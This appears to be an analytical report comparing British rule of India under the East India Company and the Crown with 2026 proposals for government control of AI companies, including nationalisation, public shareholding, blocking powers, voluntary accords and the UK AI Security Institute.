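Mill and most of his opponents agreed that Indians should not control their own government yet. In 1858, when Stanley looked for voters who might elect part of the Council, he considered the Company's shareholders and investors in Indian railways. He rejected the railway investors because they would promote their own lines over works that benefited only Indians. His objection was sensible, but it could have led him to consider giving Indians some of the votes.

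The idea already existed at the time. In 1852 the British Indian Association, a body of Calcutta landholders and professional men, petitioned Parliament for a more representative legislature that would include Indians. Soon after the rebellion, Sayyid Ahmad Khan, a Muslim judge in the Company's service, argued that its main cause was the exclusion of Indians from the legislature, because without them the government could not learn that its laws were hated. Richard Congreve, an English follower of the philosopher Auguste Comte, wanted Britain to leave and, according to Ambedkar, proposed that an international board supervise the administration until Indians could take it over.

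Mill wanted knowledgeable people to advise the minister, and he looked for them among retired officials. Sayyid Ahmad Khan's argument shows the weakness of relying on officials. They had failed to foresee the rebellion, and in 1866 they failed to recognise the famine in Orissa after Indians around them had. Indian representatives would have had their own interests, and the first ones would probably have been rich, but they could have reported what officials did not know or did not wish to hear.

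When Indians gained votes and some control over budgets, certain abuses shrank. The clearest case is the tariff, where the fiscal autonomy convention let ministers refuse Lancashire's demands. War finance changed even more. Under an agreement made early in the Second World War, India paid for its normal defence and for measures in its own interest, and Britain paid for most of the rest. By 1945 Britain owed India more than £1 billion.

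Voting does not fully explain this. The viceroy had brought India into the war in 1939 without consulting its elected politicians, and the central legislature could not vote on most military spending. Britain needed Indian goods and troops, and ministers feared the nationalist movement, which had far more supporters than there were voters. After the reforms of 1919, only about five million people could vote for the provincial councils and about one million for the central assembly. Elections and mass protest began at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which restrained ministers more.

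A vote could achieve very little where London had kept the final say. In 1923 the central assembly refused to double the tax on salt, which fell on the poorest Indians, and the viceroy, Lord Reading, used his emergency powers to impose the increase. The government dropped the increase the following year after renewed opposition in the assembly, so even a weak legislature could make an unpopular tax harder to keep.

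The Bengal famine of 1943 is the hardest case for the argument that representation would have solved India's problems, because Bengal had an elected ministry and its relief was late and badly organised. Other provinces, some also with elected ministries, restricted the movement of grain to protect their consumers. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, and independent India's experience supports him. But Bengal in 1943 was only partly self-governing. Its voters could eventually replace their provincial ministers but not the war cabinet in London, which refused much of the shipping that the Secretary of State and the viceroy requested for grain. British war spending in India had also driven up prices.

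## What does the Indian record imply for moving AI governance from firms to governments?

India's history shows what can go wrong in a transfer of power, but it is no argument for leaving advanced AI to the companies that build it. In 1858 Parliament kept the minister's authority but removed the independent body that had prepared his decisions, and the Council of India never fully replaced it. American politicians and AI executives argued for much of 2026 about moving AI governance from firms to government, and often used the word "nationalisation" for very different plans.

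### Four proposals

The most drastic proposal is public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that AI, which he called a weapon of mass destruction, should not be left to oligarchs. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that it "might be better" if the government built human-level AI, though he thought this unlikely.

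A second proposal is for the government to own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent, in shares, to a public fund. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) explains that this would give the government votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. Altman has floated a stake of only 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Mariella Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Washington already invests in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites an analyst who says the administration made these investments without the approval of Congress.

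Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has Imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

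The fourth approach is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

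### The objections

Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both outright government ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalisation, through shares or profit-sharing. He thinks competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials who partly owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and general rules, so his argument is stronger against those two proposals than against a well-drafted safety law.

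Others think safety rules would mainly help the large companies that ask for them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said only companies with armies of lawyers could cope with such rules. He also said Amodei had not considered how to control the officials who would hold the power to block, which is much the same question Mill had asked about the minister for India.

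Some safety researchers find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear that companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

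### The nearest Indian equivalents

None of these proposals or objections relies on Indian history, so the comparisons and conclusions below are this report's own. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) does compare AI companies with colonial empires, but mainly because they take data, labour and natural resources.

| Proposal | Who prepares decisions | Who has the final say | Nearest Indian equivalent |
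|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | The government | The government | Crown rule after 1858 |
| Government shares | The company | The company's board, where the government may have votes | The £400,000 a year that the Company paid the Treasury from 1767 |
| A power to block | The company | The government | The double government of 1784–1858 |
| Voluntary accord | The company | The company | The Company before 1773 |

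Mill was defending the third arrangement. By his reasoning, giving the government the power to block decisions should work better than public ownership, because under public ownership the same government would propose, approve and defend every decision.

But Mill trusted the directors with the first draft partly because the Company had nothing left to sell, whereas an AI company assessing the risks of its own model intends to sell that model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. The Indian experience suggests giving the first draft to someone who knows the subject and has no financial stake in the conclusion. Amodei's embedded evaluators might fill this role if they wrote their own reports instead of commenting on the company's. But according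 to thezvi, the companies have so far given these evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Double government also made it hard to know whom to blame. An AI company could likewise say that a regulator had approved the model that caused a disaster. Amodei, in a passage that thezvi quotes, says that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A federal law that overrode state laws would remove a second authority, much as Parliament did in 1858.

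### Ministers and legislators

Britain's ministers responsible for AI have changed even faster than its ministers for India did. Britain created its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, and by September 2025 the department had its third Secretary of State, Liz Kendall. Her predecessors, Michelle Donelan and Peter Kyle, served less than sixteen months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the Secretaries of State for India.

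Turnover among ministers did less damage in India than Mill expected, and experienced men made some of the worst mistakes. It could matter more for AI because the subject changes so quickly. Sir Charles Wood needed about two years to master Indian affairs and carry out his first reforms. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. By the time a minister had spent two years learning about AI, companies would have replaced the models studied at the start.

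Competition will also create pressure to shorten any waiting period. Amodei described Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The telegraph had a similar effect on the government of India, where ministers stopped using slow procedures once they could get an answer in days. A legal waiting period that applied to every company would be easier to keep than a voluntary one, at least until a foreign competitor caught up.

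Legislators have much better reasons to watch AI than Victorian members of Parliament had to watch India, since their own voters' jobs and safety are at stake. But even legislators who care about a subject can learn of decisions too late. The executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026) gave work on the secure deployment of frontier models to three cabinet secretaries, in consultation with the president's staff. In September a coalition that included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity asked the White House to publish its framework for AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

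The Company's charters expired, so Parliament had to hold an inquiry before it renewed them. This feature is worth copying, because an AI law that lapsed after a few years would force Congress to examine how the regulator had performed. Companies might lobby to let the law lapse, so Congress would need to make the inquiry compulsory and keep the law in force until it passed a new one.

### Organised interests

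Lancashire's manufacturers got their way over the Indian tariff in the 1890s because they had votes and everyone knew the minister could help them. AI companies have fewer workers, but they have money and expertise that governments need. They can also warn that restrictions would help China.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, thinks Anthropic has already used its influence against strong rules. In social media comments reproduced by Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophe, which Ackerman says meant more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman calls this permission to kill 50 people. That is unfair, because limiting one government power does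 not make lesser harms legal, but the draft was much weaker than the law Amodei described six weeks later. Bullock says he will change his mind if Anthropic puts real resources behind a strong bill.

If the government owned shares, it would have a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, complained to CBS News that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". The Government of India had the same conflict of interest because it earned income from opium. A public fund that owned half of each large AI company would lose money whenever a safety agency delayed a release. Sanders's plan would give the government the votes to stop a dangerous decision, but also a strong reason not to use them. Shareholding is therefore the least attractive of the four proposals for controlling risk, whatever its merits as a way to share wealth.

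Party politics may not stop governments from taking over AI governance from firms. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for embracing federal stakes in private companies, and *Reason* complains that the right justifies these stakes as national security and the left as democracy. Such agreement could lead both parties into the same mistake and give neither a reason to expose it, as in British policy on India.

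### Mill's conditions and the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest modern equivalent of the Council of India, because its experts advise ministers who make the decisions. According to LawAI, the institute has a reputation as a model of government-backed testing, and Germany is drawing on it for its own institute.

The British government founded the institute in 2023 without an Act of Parliament and made it part of the science department. Ministers chose its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Its staff test AI models, in some cases before release, and publish much of what they find. They can choose what to study, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

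The table applies most of Mill's conditions for an effective council. It leaves out the number of members and the weekly meetings, which have no useful equivalent.

| Mill's condition | The institute | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Members who do not depend on the minister | Civil servants in a minister's department | No |
| The first draft | Staff write the technical findings, while other officials draft policy | Partly |
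| Control of the office staff | Recruits its own specialists, under civil service rules | Partly |
| Written reasons when the minister overrules it | No law requires them | No |
| A veto | None | No |
| Long experience of the subject | Many staff came from AI companies and universities | Yes |
| Advice on secret business | Sees some unreleased models, if companies agree | Partly |

The AI Security Institute has the expertise that Mill wanted but few of the powers. In February 2025 Kyle changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower task may have been sensible, but Kyle could impose it just by announcing it, as Wood could change the order in which the Council saw drafts.

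In the 1870s the Council's members defied even the minister who had appointed most of them, because their careers were over and Parliament could demand their written dissents. Many of the institute's staff are in mid-career and may later want jobs in government or at the companies they test. They are therefore in a weaker position than the Council's members were, and publishing their advice would help them more than changing who appoints them. Parliament could require a minister who rejected the institute's advice to publish the advice and his reasons, with a delay if needed for security.

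The same gap could appear in an American agency with the power to block AI models. Agencies normally have to explain their orders, and a company could ask a court to overturn an arbitrary one. Courts are much more reluctant to review an agency's decision to do nothing. If the testers recommended blocking a model and the agency's political head let it through, the public might never find out. Mill's rule about written reasons would therefore be most useful when the government decides not to act.

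Whoever appoints the experts will have few to choose from. Hot Air objects that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Hot Air is a partisan site and treats these ties as proof of a scheme, but Parliament's inquiries into the East India Company had a similar problem, because they heard mainly from administrators. Experts with such ties can still be right, but Congress could reduce the risk of bias by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators. The White House accord leaves both tasks to the companies.

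### Governments as users of AI

British ministers used India, above all its army, for their own purposes, and they repeatedly charged Indian taxpayers for wars that served Britain. A government that controls AI would likewise be one of its most powerful users.

According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic refused a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat, which would have forced many of its business partners to cut ties, and Anthropic sued. The department had a reasonable argument that a contractor should not set military policy. But under public ownership, there would have been no separate company to object.

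LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say in major government uses of AI, roughly like the Senate's say in senior appointments. It argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have values and interests of their own, and AI systems that replaced them might not.

Parliament's rule on Indian war spending was a weak safeguard because ministers could send troops first and ask for consent afterwards. A rule for AI would have to require consent before the government started using a system, and define emergencies narrowly.

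### Why the record does not favour the companies

Mill never argued that a company should govern without supervision. The Company came closest to doing so in the years before 1773, with disastrous results for Bengal. AI companies do not rule territory or collect taxes, but they resemble that earlier Company more than the one Mill defended in that they make money from the activity that needs controlling. They also compete, which gives customers a choice but can lead each company to take risks because the others do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, admits that commercial incentives can drive such a race to the bottom.

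The record of voluntary disclosure is not reassuring either. European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks unclear wording in the law may be partly responsible. Amodei, who runs a large tech company himself, wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

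Governments are not always more cautious than companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how Amodei called in September for a slower pace, which several rival executives supported and Trump refused. A government that owned the companies and shared Trump's view could have pressed ahead whatever their managers thought. If the government instead has the power to block a model, either it or the company can hold the model back. That is a good reason to prefer a blocking power to public ownership, but both may still want to go ahead, as ministers and the Company's officials did with many policies that harmed Indians.

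The indigo dispute is the clearest Indian example against leaving power with the people closest to the business. Officials in Calcutta were ready to give the planters much of what they wanted, and Wood overruled them. A voluntary accord gives nobody the authority to overrule decisions in this way.

### People without a vote

Mill's main argument was that a government serves people badly when they cannot remove it. Government control of AI would pose this problem much less for Americans than Crown rule did for Indians, because Americans will live with the results of their government's decisions and can vote against it. However, elections held every two or four years are a slow remedy given how quickly AI develops.

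The argument applies more directly to people in other countries. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an agency in Washington could decide which models reach the rest of the world. It would have little reason to weigh the effects on people abroad. Leaving the decision to the companies would not give those people a vote either, though some of them would be customers.

Foreigners have governments of their own, an advantage that Indians lacked. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its market. In Italy the Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from large technology companies, though Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that private Italian or European firms could also keep Italy in control of its data. Small and poor countries have less bargaining power and may have no experts to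 test a model. They would benefit if an American agency had to share its safety findings with other governments before a model's release. Sharing the findings would also open the agency to criticism from some governments whose voters did not stand to profit from the model.
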